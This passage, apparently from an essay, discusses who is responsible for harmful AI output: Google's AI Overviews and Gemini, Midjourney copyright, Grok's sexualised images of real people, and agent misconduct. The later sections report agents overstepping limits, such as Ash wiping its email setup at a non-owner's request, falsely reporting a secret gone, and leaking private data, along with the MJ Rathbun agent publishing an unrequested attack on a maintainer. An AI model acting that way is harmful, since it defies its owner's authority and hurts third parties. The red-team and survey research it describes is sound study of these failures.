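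The same search terms later produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the business with a dubious one. Google attributed the change to machine learning. This came close to the counterfactual test, although the web pages behind the overview may also have changed. It suggests that the same question would have been harmless with a better system, much as Uber's test route would have been.

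PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) identifies three reasons for the decision. The overviews used their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would have left the publishers without a remedy.

The point about remedies depends on a German rule that search engines must act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they can't check every page they link to. The publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites, which had never made the claims. If Google also had to act only on obvious violations, the law itself would have created a responsibility gap, because nobody would have had to withdraw a false claim that took research to refute. Unlike an ordinary search engine, Google could have found the mistake without contacting anyone, by comparing the overview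 with its sources.

Liability of this kind requires no fault, so the injunction doesn't show that Google was to blame for the first overview. Google's later conduct looks worse. The publishers complained by letter and through Google's online form on 2 February 2026. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. According to the court, Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after these complaints.

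### "Users know they have to check"

Google argued that sensible users see the links, understand that an overview is based on other people's web pages, and know that they mustn't trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that people are usually liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link.

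Google's defence also concerns users, but the victims here were the publishers. A warning may shift some responsibility to users who ignore it and are harmed themselves, but the publishers hadn't typed anything and couldn't make their customers open the links. Even if every reader who trusted the overview was careless, the publishers would have lost the same customers. Google could also foresee that many readers wouldn't check, just as Uber should have foreseen that its operators would stop watching the road. A reader who repeats the accusation in an online review without opening any links is responsible for doing so, but that doesn't reduce Google's responsibility.

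The injunction is in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews*. It is unclear whether Google has appealed.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is considering a case in which the user specified the text to be summarised. In July 2023 a news site about Lake Balaton, run by the Hungarian firm Like Company, reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to keep dolphins in an aquarium by the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini added critics who doubted that the dolphins would adapt and a pool of 1,000 cubic metres that measured 25 by 15 metres and was 5 metres deep, none of which was in the article. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a pool with those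 dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Like Company accuses Google of infringing the right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their articles. The Hungarian court hearing the case put four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which lists them in its *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). One is whether it counts as reproduction by the provider when a user's instruction matches or refers to the text of an article and the chatbot then displays some or all of the article.

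An instruction that contains an article differs from one that only refers to it. If the user pastes in the whole article and Gemini repeats it, the words come from the instruction, as in OpenAI's riddle. The request about the dolphins only identifies the article, which Gemini can then fetch from the web. The fetched text comes from the machine's observations, whereas the lyrics in GEMA's case came from the model. But since Google built the system that fetches the article, the user did not supply its words, just as GEMA's lawyers did not supply the lyrics.

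Google replied that Gemini had "hallucinated" most of its answer. This is a reasonable defence against an accusation of copying, because invented material isn't a copy. It didn't help OpenAI, because the real lines were still recognisable among the invented ones. It would have weakened Google's position in the AI Overviews case, where the court treated the statements as Google's own partly because they were invented.

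Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises it. Szpunar thinks the publishers' right protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it. In his view, a chatbot can infringe the right if it obtains the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

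Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for such uses in either of two situations:

- they are inherent in its business model;
- it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

A user's reference to a particular article therefore doesn't determine who reproduced it. The first condition seems to fit ordinary requests for news. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) calls it "now routine" for people to use chatbots to get news, so a provider could hardly describe a summary of an article as an unexpected use.

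The second condition works better than the Munich court's idea of control when a user defeats a safeguard. If a provider has effective filters and someone extracts an article with an elaborate trick, the provider has done what it should. But somebody has to decide which measures are adequate. Hong, who covered the hearing for Courthouse News, reports that Google's lawyer admitted statistical systems can't completely rule out reproducing existing text. If no provider can prevent every copy, the standard has to allow for some failures, and judges would need something like the tolerance level Simpson and Müller proposed for weapons.

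Like Company may lose even if the court follows Szpunar, who, Rijo reports, doubts that the summary about the dolphins infringed the company's right. His opinion is only advice, and the court hasn't ruled yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

### Who presses the button?

American copyright law may lead to a different answer. In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Michael Goodyear explains that a direct infringer must have acted with "volition", which concerns who willed or caused the copying or, as one court put it, "who actually presses the button". American courts relied on this requirement when machines began to do the copying. If a customer tells a company's remote video recorder to tape a programme, the customer makes the copy.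 German law reaches the same result for radio recorders.

Recorders show that the counterfactual test needs care. If the station had broadcast something else, the same instruction would have produced a different recording, so the content doesn't come from the user, but it doesn't come from the recording service either. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its own model on the lyrics, which is a good reason to treat the company less like a recording service and more like the station.

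Goodyear doesn't take the question about the button literally. A literal reading would nearly always make the user the infringer, because the user types the prompt. In his example, a student called Shane asks the chatbot Claude to write a love song for his boyfriend, and doesn't notice that the words resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane didn't ask for that song or anything like it. Claude's provider, Anthropic, had no interest in copying it and had probably taken precautions. Goodyear concludes that in most such cases neither the user nor the provider acted with volition. He makes exceptions for users who try to obtain a copy and for developers whose systems infringe most of the time.

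Shane resembles Ben, who named only a goal. GEMA's lawyers named a particular song, so they look more like the customer who picks a programme to record. An American court might therefore treat the user as the copier, although the Munich court refused to. Goodyear's example also treats two acts as one. Shane didn't mean to copy anyone's lyrics, but he chose to sing them and post the recording on YouTube, where it got 100,000 views, and that was his own act even if he has a good excuse.

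Goodyear proposes that courts treat the AI system as the direct infringer by giving it legal personality, as companies have. Developers and users would be liable only if they encouraged an infringement, or knew about it and materially contributed to it. A developer who learned of a specific problem would have to prevent similar copying in the future. Goodyear thinks that automatic liability could keep new companies out of the market and wouldn't necessarily prevent copying, because neither developers nor users control the output precisely. He adds that the US Copyright Office already refuses to register AI-generated works for lack of such control.

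The proposal avoids an obstacle like the one Spadaro found in the law of war, where superior responsibility fails unless a subordinate has committed a crime. A developer's secondary liability likewise requires that someone else has infringed, and Goodyear's legal fiction treats the machine as the infringer. But the machine has no money, so a songwriter would have no one to claim from for copying that took place before the developer knew of it, unless the developer or a user had encouraged it.

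Much then depends on what counts as knowing. In the AI Overviews case, the Munich court left open whether a provider might have to check a statement only after someone complains. That could be fair for a mistake about one company, which Google may have had no reason to expect. Memorised lyrics are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had known for years that its models would reproduce some of their training data. Under Goodyear's standard, OpenAI could still wait for someone to tell it which songs, although a commander who knows that her drone sometimes bombs the wrong people can't wait for someone to identify them.

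## Pictures made from prompts: credit for art and blame for illegal images

Goodyear mentions that the US Copyright Office won't register AI-generated works because users have too little control over them. But someone who asks a machine for a sexualised picture of a neighbour may have no more control over the result, and hardly anyone would accept that lack of control as an excuse. Either credit and blame require different things, or one of these judgments is wrong.

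### A prize-winning picture

In 2022 the Colorado State Fair gave its top prize for digital art to Jason Allen for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He made the picture with Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written prompts, and then revised it in Photoshop. The Copyright Office refused to register it and rejected both of his requests to reconsider. He sued in September 2024, as McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* recounts.

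In a January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office took the general position that copyright covers AI output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Writing prompts isn't enough, but users can meet this standard by creatively arranging or altering outputs, or by putting in their own work that remains recognisable.

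The reasoning depends on an old rule that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea. The Office tried a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the machine added, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and a human hand that didn't belong there. The prompt supplied the idea but few of the details that copyright protects.

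This conclusion could change with the technology. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office as limiting the conclusion to "current generally available technology". *AI prompt results aren’t protected by copyright, says US Copyright Office* reports that the Office also accepted that a future system might follow a user's instructions so closely that its own contribution became mechanical.

Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector may have worked hard but didn't paint the picture. American copyright law doesn't reward effort alone. The Office also counts the 624 prompts against Allen, arguing that someone who controlled the result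 wouldn't have needed so many.

The Office has better evidence in Midjourney's own instructions to its users. Midjourney starts each picture from random noise, and the company warned that anything a prompt left out "will be randomized". It added that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

The number of attempts is weaker evidence. A wildlife photographer may take 600 pictures of a kingfisher to get a good one, and American law usually protects that picture. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), Allen similarly complains that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. The Office responds by citing an 1884 Supreme Court case in which a photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and the light. This distinguishes Allen from a portrait photographer, but a wildlife photographer doesn't pose the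 kingfisher either, and instead chooses where to stand, how to frame the bird and when to release the shutter. Those choices show in the picture, and Allen would have to point to comparable choices that show in his.

### What 624 attempts can control

Suppose one in 200 of Midjourney's pictures would have satisfied Allen, and each attempt was independent of the others. The probability of getting at least one such picture in 624 attempts is

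1 − (199/200)^624 ≈ 0.96.

Allen would then have been almost certain to get some picture that matched his idea, but which one he got would have been luck. In Himmelreich's terms, he came close to robust tracking control over a probabilistic outcome but had very little control over the particular picture. Copyright covers the particular picture, so this supports the Office's position.

It also understates what Allen did. The Office argues that nothing suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true, but Allen had seen hundreds of results by the time he wrote that prompt. If he learned from them, his chances of getting the image he wanted improved as he went along.

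More reliable machines wouldn't settle who the author is. Many image generators let users fix the random starting point, after which the same prompt and settings always produce the same picture. The user then has robust tracking control over the picture but still hasn't chosen the cat's breed. Similarly, someone who presses B7 on a jukebox reliably gets a certain song but didn't write it. Authorship seems to depend less on whether the instruction reliably produces the output than on how many of the output's features follow the user's choices.

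The Beijing Internet Court gave more weight to those choices in November 2023. A man named Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and a blogger published it alongside a poem without his permission. The court held that Li was the author because he had selected and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted them after seeing the first results. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan. The American Office concentrates instead on what the user left to the machine. Both can be true of the same picture, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a user must decide to count as the author.

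Allen's case was still undecided on 7 July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared. He could have avoided much of the dispute by disclaiming the part that Midjourney had generated. The Office was willing to register his own changes on that condition, but he wanted copyright in the whole picture.

Ankit Sahni, who sued the Office in May 2026, may have a better claim. According to IP & Media Law Updates, he took a photograph of a sunset and told a program to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The composition came from his photograph, so his choices determined more of the result. The Office's brief against Allen also expressly leaves aside newer models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. This matters for the pictures users requested from Grok, because many were edited photographs of real people.

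### "Anyone using or prompting Grok"

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025, reports emerged that users were getting it to undress women and children in photographs, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The research group AI Forensics studied posts from the last week of December and found that 53 per cent of the pictures it examined showed people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reports. A person in minimal attire may have consented, or may not exist, so these figures don't show how many of the pictures were illegal.

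X responded in early January with a warning from its safety account that "anyone using or prompting Grok" to produce illegal material would be treated like someone who uploads it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reproduces the statement. X also said that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* adds that X promised to report harmful outputs to the police.

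This is a fair judgment about the users. A man who asks Grok to undress his neighbour wants such a picture and knows what he is asking for. He doesn't control the shadows or the exact pose, but any such picture would wrong her. To be responsible, he needs to control only whether Grok produces one, and he does if it usually complies. The Copyright Office can therefore deny him authorship of the particular picture while a court convicts him for obtaining it.

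The comparison with uploading describes X's own role much less convincingly. When a user uploads a finished picture, X only hosts it, but here X's own chatbot made the picture and could have refused. The Munich court made a similar distinction between recording services and OpenAI, whose model had itself supplied the lyrics.

### What the regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X did enough to assess and reduce the risk of these pictures spreading, and whether X removed them quickly (Ofcom, 2026). X says it has since taken measures to address the problem. The maximum fine is 18 million pounds or 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

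All of these questions concern X's own conduct, so X can't answer them by pointing to what its users typed. But the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, mainly covers services on which people share content with other users. Most of the Act doesn't apply when someone makes a picture in the separate Grok app without a web search or any way of sharing it with other users. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must check users' ages, but that doesn't help an adult victim. Ofcom therefore said in February that it couldn't investigate xAI over illegal pictures made in the app.

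So two users could send the same prompt to the same model, one on X and one in the app, and the Act's main duties would apply only to the first case. This distinction makes some sense because a picture that thousands of people see usually does more harm, but it is a poor guide to who is responsible for making the picture. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is covering part of the gap by investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built in adequate safeguards against harmful pictures of real people.

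British law also became stricter with users. It was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been illegal to create such an image or to request one. Because the request is itself an offence, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the user rather than Grok "made" the picture. This is unusual among the cases so far. Ben, for example, did nothing wrong merely by asking an agent to cut his bills.

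Ofcom had not issued any notice of contravention to X or xAI when it answered a freedom of information request in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*. If it finds a breach, it has to issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. It was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in its October statement.

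The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms like X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. In the United States, California's attorney general began investigating xAI the same month. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, so a platform's duty under the Act begins only after someone has published the picture.

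### Why credit may need more than blame

The difference between a particular picture and a kind of picture explains why Allen can lack copyright while a Grok user deserves blame. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general explanation. On traditional theories, people can deserve blame for a bad result they didn't intend if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice.

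They were writing about language models, but one can test the idea with two pictures. Suppose Clara, a nurse, has posted a photograph of herself on X. One colleague asks Grok to put her in a spacesuit, and another asks it to take off her clothes. Both requests are one sentence long and equally detailed. Grok complies both times and generates the light, the background and everything else the request doesn't specify.

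The two colleagues had equal control over the result, yet most people would think the first deserves little credit as an artist and the second deserves serious blame. The table adds two variations.

| What the colleague does | If the picture is good | If the picture is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for it once, in one sentence | Little credit | Serious blame |
| Asks for it 600 times, improving the prompt | More credit | More serious blame |
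| Asks for something else and posts the result without looking | No credit | Blame, if the colleague should have known the risk |

The last row best supports the asymmetry, because carelessness can justify blame but never credit. Suppose a colleague asks Grok for a picture of Clara on a beach and posts it without looking at it. If the picture shows her undressed, and the colleague knew Grok had done this to other women, posting it unseen was reckless. If the picture happens to be a masterpiece, nobody would admire the colleague for it.

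Effort (the middle row) can affect both credit and blame, but only credit requires it. Effort can increase blame because someone who tries 600 times to make a nude image of a colleague could have stopped after any attempt.

The comparison also mixes artistic and moral judgment, since the first colleague lacks credit for an artistic achievement while the second bears moral blame. Suppose Clara is in hospital and has always wanted to be an astronaut. A colleague who sends her the spacesuit picture has done something kind and deserves thanks, even if it took ten seconds. The colleague who undressed her in a picture is no less to blame if the fake is clumsy. Much of the asymmetry disappears when we compare kindness, rather than artistic skill, with cruelty, and what remains is mostly the difference over carelessness.

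This doesn't refute Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who write mostly about work and study, where credit usually does mean credit for an achievement. They worry that employees who supervise language models will be blamed for mistakes but get little recognition when things go well. They also want authors to disclose whether, how and why they used a language model, and to submit the prompts and resulting text with the article. They did so themselves after using ChatGPT for brainstorming. Readers could then at least see how much of the work was the author's, which an editor can't judge from the finished text.

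### Pictures made by a collective

The Copyright Office and Allen both treat the question as whether he is the author of the Midjourney picture. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, think it is misleading to look for a single creator. They argue that users, artists whose work trained the system and even the system itself can all be creators to some degree. How much credit each deserves depends on several features of their contribution, including:

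- how different the output would have been without it;
- how much control they had over the output;
- how original the contribution was;
- how much time and effort it took.

They imagine Jake, who types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever comes out, and Jo, who keeps refining her prompts until she gets the picture she wants. Jo has a much stronger claim to credit. She would still have it if her first attempt had produced the right picture, provided that she could and would have corrected a wrong one. On this view, Allen deserves credit for his idea and his persistence, but has to share the credit for the picture with Midjourney and with the artists whose pictures it learned from.

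This seems a more realistic account of credit than an all-or-nothing answer. People readily credit a film's director, editor and camera crew for the same scene. This account wouldn't help an official who has to grant or refuse a copyright registration, and Khosrowi and colleagues say they aren't offering a recipe for distributing copyright.

Khosrowi and colleagues also include responsibility for harmful outputs in the question of who created them, but their approach needs another condition for blame. If we measured blame by contribution, Clara would share it, because the undressed picture of her required her photograph and nobody else could have supplied her face. The photographers whose work trained Grok also contributed, and they surely don't deserve blame for this picture, even if they may deserve credit for a beautiful one. Kiener's account of answerability avoids this problem because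 it requires that a person had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The colleague and the company had that obligation, but Clara and the photographers didn't.

The collective view is more helpful about developers. Khosrowi and colleagues argue that developers usually aren't co-creators of a specific output, because they aren't involved in making it, but that they are responsible for a system's general tendencies. This fits Grok well, because xAI couldn't have predicted that someone would ask for a picture of Clara, but it could have predicted that people would ask for pictures of women they knew.

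Khosrowi and colleagues' most controversial claim is that the machine can be a creator. A user who asks Midjourney to picture the feeling of not having told their parents "I love you" often enough may have no idea what that would look like. Khosrowi and colleagues think Midjourney makes an original contribution if it finds a fitting image that nobody has made before.

By contrast, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, deny that a chatbot can be the author of a text. An author normally knows that they are writing and what they are writing about, can promise or assert things, and can take responsibility for the result. In their example, Alice hands in an excellent paper that ChatGPT wrote. If she had written it herself, her teacher could ask what she meant by a sentence and expect her to explain or defend it. Van Woudenberg and colleagues think ChatGPT lacks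 the beliefs and intentions that such a conversation requires.

This seems right about answerability, but it doesn't rule out Midjourney's kind of contribution. Khosrowi and colleagues use "creator" broadly, for anything that contributes significantly to an output. A machine could be a creator in that sense without being able to answer for anything.

American law reaches the same conclusion about machines as van Woudenberg and colleagues, though for different reasons. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an AI system couldn't be an author. One reason was that copyright generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death, which makes little sense for software. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

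The user isn't necessarily the author instead, since Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that some AI-generated works have no author at all. Having nobody to credit for a picture is easier to tolerate than having nobody to blame for one, because a missing author is a nuisance for someone who wants to sell the picture but doesn't wrong anybody in the way an AI-generated nude of Clara does.

People can also become answerable for something they didn't compose if they adopt it. A manager who tells a secretary what a letter should convey, then signs it, is answerable for its wording. The colleague who posts the picture of Clara has also adopted it. The Copyright Office says Allen can't become the author of Midjourney's picture by adopting it. That may be correct for copyright, but adopting a harmful picture is enough to make someone answerable for spreading it.

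### Does blaming the user leave less for the provider?

Khosrowi and colleagues treat control as zero-sum, so the less control the user has, the more the machine has. This is plausible for features like the cat's breed, which either the prompt or the machine has to settle, but not for preventing a picture. The colleague could have prevented the picture of Clara by not asking for it, and the company could have done so by making Grok refuse. Each had full power to prevent it, and neither had less because of the other.

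Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the request and the company's decision to let Grok comply therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1, as Ben and his agent's developer did. Even if X is right that the colleague is fully responsible, that does not reduce X's own responsibility.

Blame depends on more than this formula, and it doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, so one party's blame can change a lot without a matching change in the other's. Suppose the company had trained Grok to refuse such requests, and the colleague got around this with an elaborate trick. The colleague would be at least as much to blame as before, and the company much less, because it had taken reasonable precautions. Now suppose the company took no precautions, but the person who asked was a ten-year-old who didn't understand what the picture would do to Clara. The child would be much less to blame than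 the colleague, but the company's failure would be the same.

X might object that its adult users chose to break the law, and that their choice breaks the causal chain under the doctrine of proximate cause. This would be a good defence for the manufacturer of a pencil that somebody used to draw Clara, but it is much weaker for a company whose machine makes the picture on request, because a safeguard would be meant to stop such requests. After the first reports appeared, the company could hardly call further requests unforeseeable.

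The company's decisions can also affect far more pictures than any one user's. If 10,000 people each request one such picture, each is responsible for one, and a user who decides against it spares at most one victim. If a single safeguard would have blocked all 10,000 pictures, the company's decision not to install it made a difference to every one of them. Suspending accounts afterwards is worthwhile, but Grok can still produce such pictures for the next user who requests one.

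People seem to judge in a similar way when an instruction is explicitly criminal. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed Henry for ordering the bank hack about as much when the story included a developer at fault as when it didn't. His blame did seem to fall when he had set only a harmless goal. A company could therefore reasonably share the blame with a user who asked for a holiday picture and got something worse, but it can't expect a user's malice to excuse it.

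Compensation is different because Clara's loss is limited. If a court ordered X to compensate her in full, she couldn't collect the same money again from the colleague, though X might try to recover some of it from him. He would still have to explain why he asked for the picture, even though he would owe her less money.

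## Software agents that do what they were not asked to do

The colleague who asked Grok to undress Clara got the picture he wanted. Software agents can also do harm that nobody requested, and they sometimes follow requests from people who have no authority over them. In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make such agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven of the resulting cases.

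The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to email, files, chat channels and a command line. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also write to it. The user who instructs an agent is therefore not always its owner.

### The agent that reset its email

Natalie, one of the researchers, gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for other ways and offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then wiped its email setup, which Chris had to reinstall by hand. Ash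 reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault and list five candidates:

- Natalie, who made the request;
- Ash, which carried it out;
- Chris, who hadn't restricted who could give Ash instructions;
- the developers of OpenClaw, who gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line;
- the provider of the language model, whose training left it open to this kind of pressure.

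They don't choose among them. Ash's place on the list is odd, because they say elsewhere that they use "responsibility" to mean only the accountability of humans and institutions.

The four questions help a little. Ash wouldn't have reset the account without Natalie's request. Her first request, to delete one email, might have ended differently if Ash had had the right tool. But when she confirmed the reset, she knew what Ash was proposing, so she had specified the output almost as exactly as Anna specified her payment. A stranger who did this to Chris would deserve most of the blame, but Natalie probably deserves none because she was taking part in an experiment that invited people to break the agents. Chris gave no instruction that led to the reset, so any responsibility he has comes from how he set up the agent.

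In a second case, an agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny. A researcher called Aditya, who had no authority over the mailbox, asked for the Social Security number in one of the emails, and Jarvis refused. When he asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number and Danny's bank details and medical information. Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the privacy breach lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. As with the picture of Clara, it seems that both can be responsible.

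### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

In the best-known incident of this kind, nobody asked for the harmful output, at least if the agent's owner is telling the truth. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

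The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the owner said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and blog frequently about its work. The owner said that when the agent reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

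The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared. One line of the owner's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials before and after it suggest that the owner left out a "not".

The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God". The file included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

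Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the research and writing supports the first explanation, as does the apology the agent later posted. But no outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the anonymous owner had good reason to play down their part.

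Suppose the owner's account is true. The article wouldn't exist without the instruction to fix bugs and blog about it, but such an instruction would usually produce dull posts about code. The owner therefore lacked robust tracking control over the attack on Shambaugh. The owner did control the risk created by letting an agent with a combative personality publish unsupervised. The instruction "You respond, dont ask me" increased that risk because it discouraged the agent from checking with the owner, the one person who could have stopped it.

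The owner's later conduct is harder to excuse, because ignorance of what the agent might write can't explain it. After the agent reported that people were angry about the article, the owner told it to "act more professional" and was still running it six days after publication. The article stayed up even after the apology.

### What users can expect

An owner could have known that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, although an attack on a named person was new. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, which they divided into 23 categories. The table shows the five that bear most directly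 on instructions and permission.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 1.3% |

The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was about agents that kept running without getting anywhere. These figures do not measure how often agents fail, since people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a task that went well. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

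Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five categories. Users tended to think that the types of failure they considered more severe were also harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Someone like Ben may therefore know roughly what can go wrong and still be unable to catch it in time, which is a good reason to limit beforehand what the agent can do.

Yet users most often named changing their instructions as the longer-term remedy (36 per cent of the remedies). This seems a weak precaution against a machine that has just failed to follow instructions, although it may be becoming more effective, as failures to follow instructions, plans or expected procedures fell from 31 to 21 per cent of the reports over the 18 months.

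### Does the machine's choice break the causal chain?

If a human assistant hired to fix bugs had published the attack on Shambaugh, most people would blame the assistant before the employer. MJ Rathbun also chose a target, did research and published its conclusions. The car in Tempe misread a pedestrian, and ChatGPT reproduced memorised lyrics, but neither came up with a project of its own. This raises the question of whether the doctrine of proximate cause should let only a responsible person's choice break the causal chain.

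The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of such choices in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze spreads the flames and a forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it. On their view, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person who intends the harm breaks the causal chain.

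An act that isn't free or informed doesn't break the chain of causation. If a poisoner hands a nurse a deadly dose labelled as medicine and the nurse gives it to a patient, the poisoner has killed the patient, and the nurse is only the poisoner's "innocent agent". In another of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an impostor took Chris's display name, opened a new private channel, and got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and settings. Ash was in much the same position as the nurse, so its part in the deletion does not excuse the impostor.

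There is a reasonable case for treating MJ Rathbun more like the man with the petrol. As far as anyone knows, nobody deceived it or ordered it to attack Shambaugh. It could have improved its code or moved on to another project. The agent's own choice of what to write explains the article much better than the owner's instructions do. Similarly, Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI that chose to rob a bank more than they blamed the user who had only asked for money.

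However, the agent acted from a personality file that its owner had at least partly written and could rewrite at any time. Human assistants don't choose their characters either, but their employers can't edit those characters, whereas the agent's owner could have deleted the line about not standing down.

A second objection is that the rule usually excuses the first person because somebody else can answer for the harm. The smoker is excused, but the man with the petrol still answers for the forest. MJ Rathbun is at most what Himmelreich calls a merely minimal agent, so if its choice excused the owner, nobody would answer for the article. This removes the usual reason for excusing the owner, but it doesn't prove that the owner is responsible, since Matthias and Sparrow expected such responsibility gaps.

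The law would also give odd results if a machine's choice broke the causal chain. Someone who hires a killer is guilty although the killer acts freely, because separate rules cover people who get others to commit crimes. Those rules usually require that the other person has committed a crime, and a machine can't, as Spadaro argued about drones. If the AI that Henry ordered to rob a bank were free enough to break the causal chain but unable to commit a crime, Henry might escape liability under both sets of rules.

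The objections seem stronger, at least for present-day agents. Even if they failed, the owner might still be liable. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a customer's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took a diamond bracelet. The decorator had to pay even though the thief acted entirely freely, because locking the door was the decorator's job and its purpose was to prevent theft. An owner who gives an agent a public blog and tells it not to ask questions has similarly failed to guard against what it might publish.

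### What a capable agent must have learned

Hart and Honoré's rule requires the later actor to be informed. Two formal results suggest that a sufficiently capable machine must be at least partly informed. The more general one is *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and colleagues, and its proof works like a series of bets.

Suppose an outsider wants to know how likely an agent thinks customers are to answer a reminder email. The outsider can find out without looking inside the machine:

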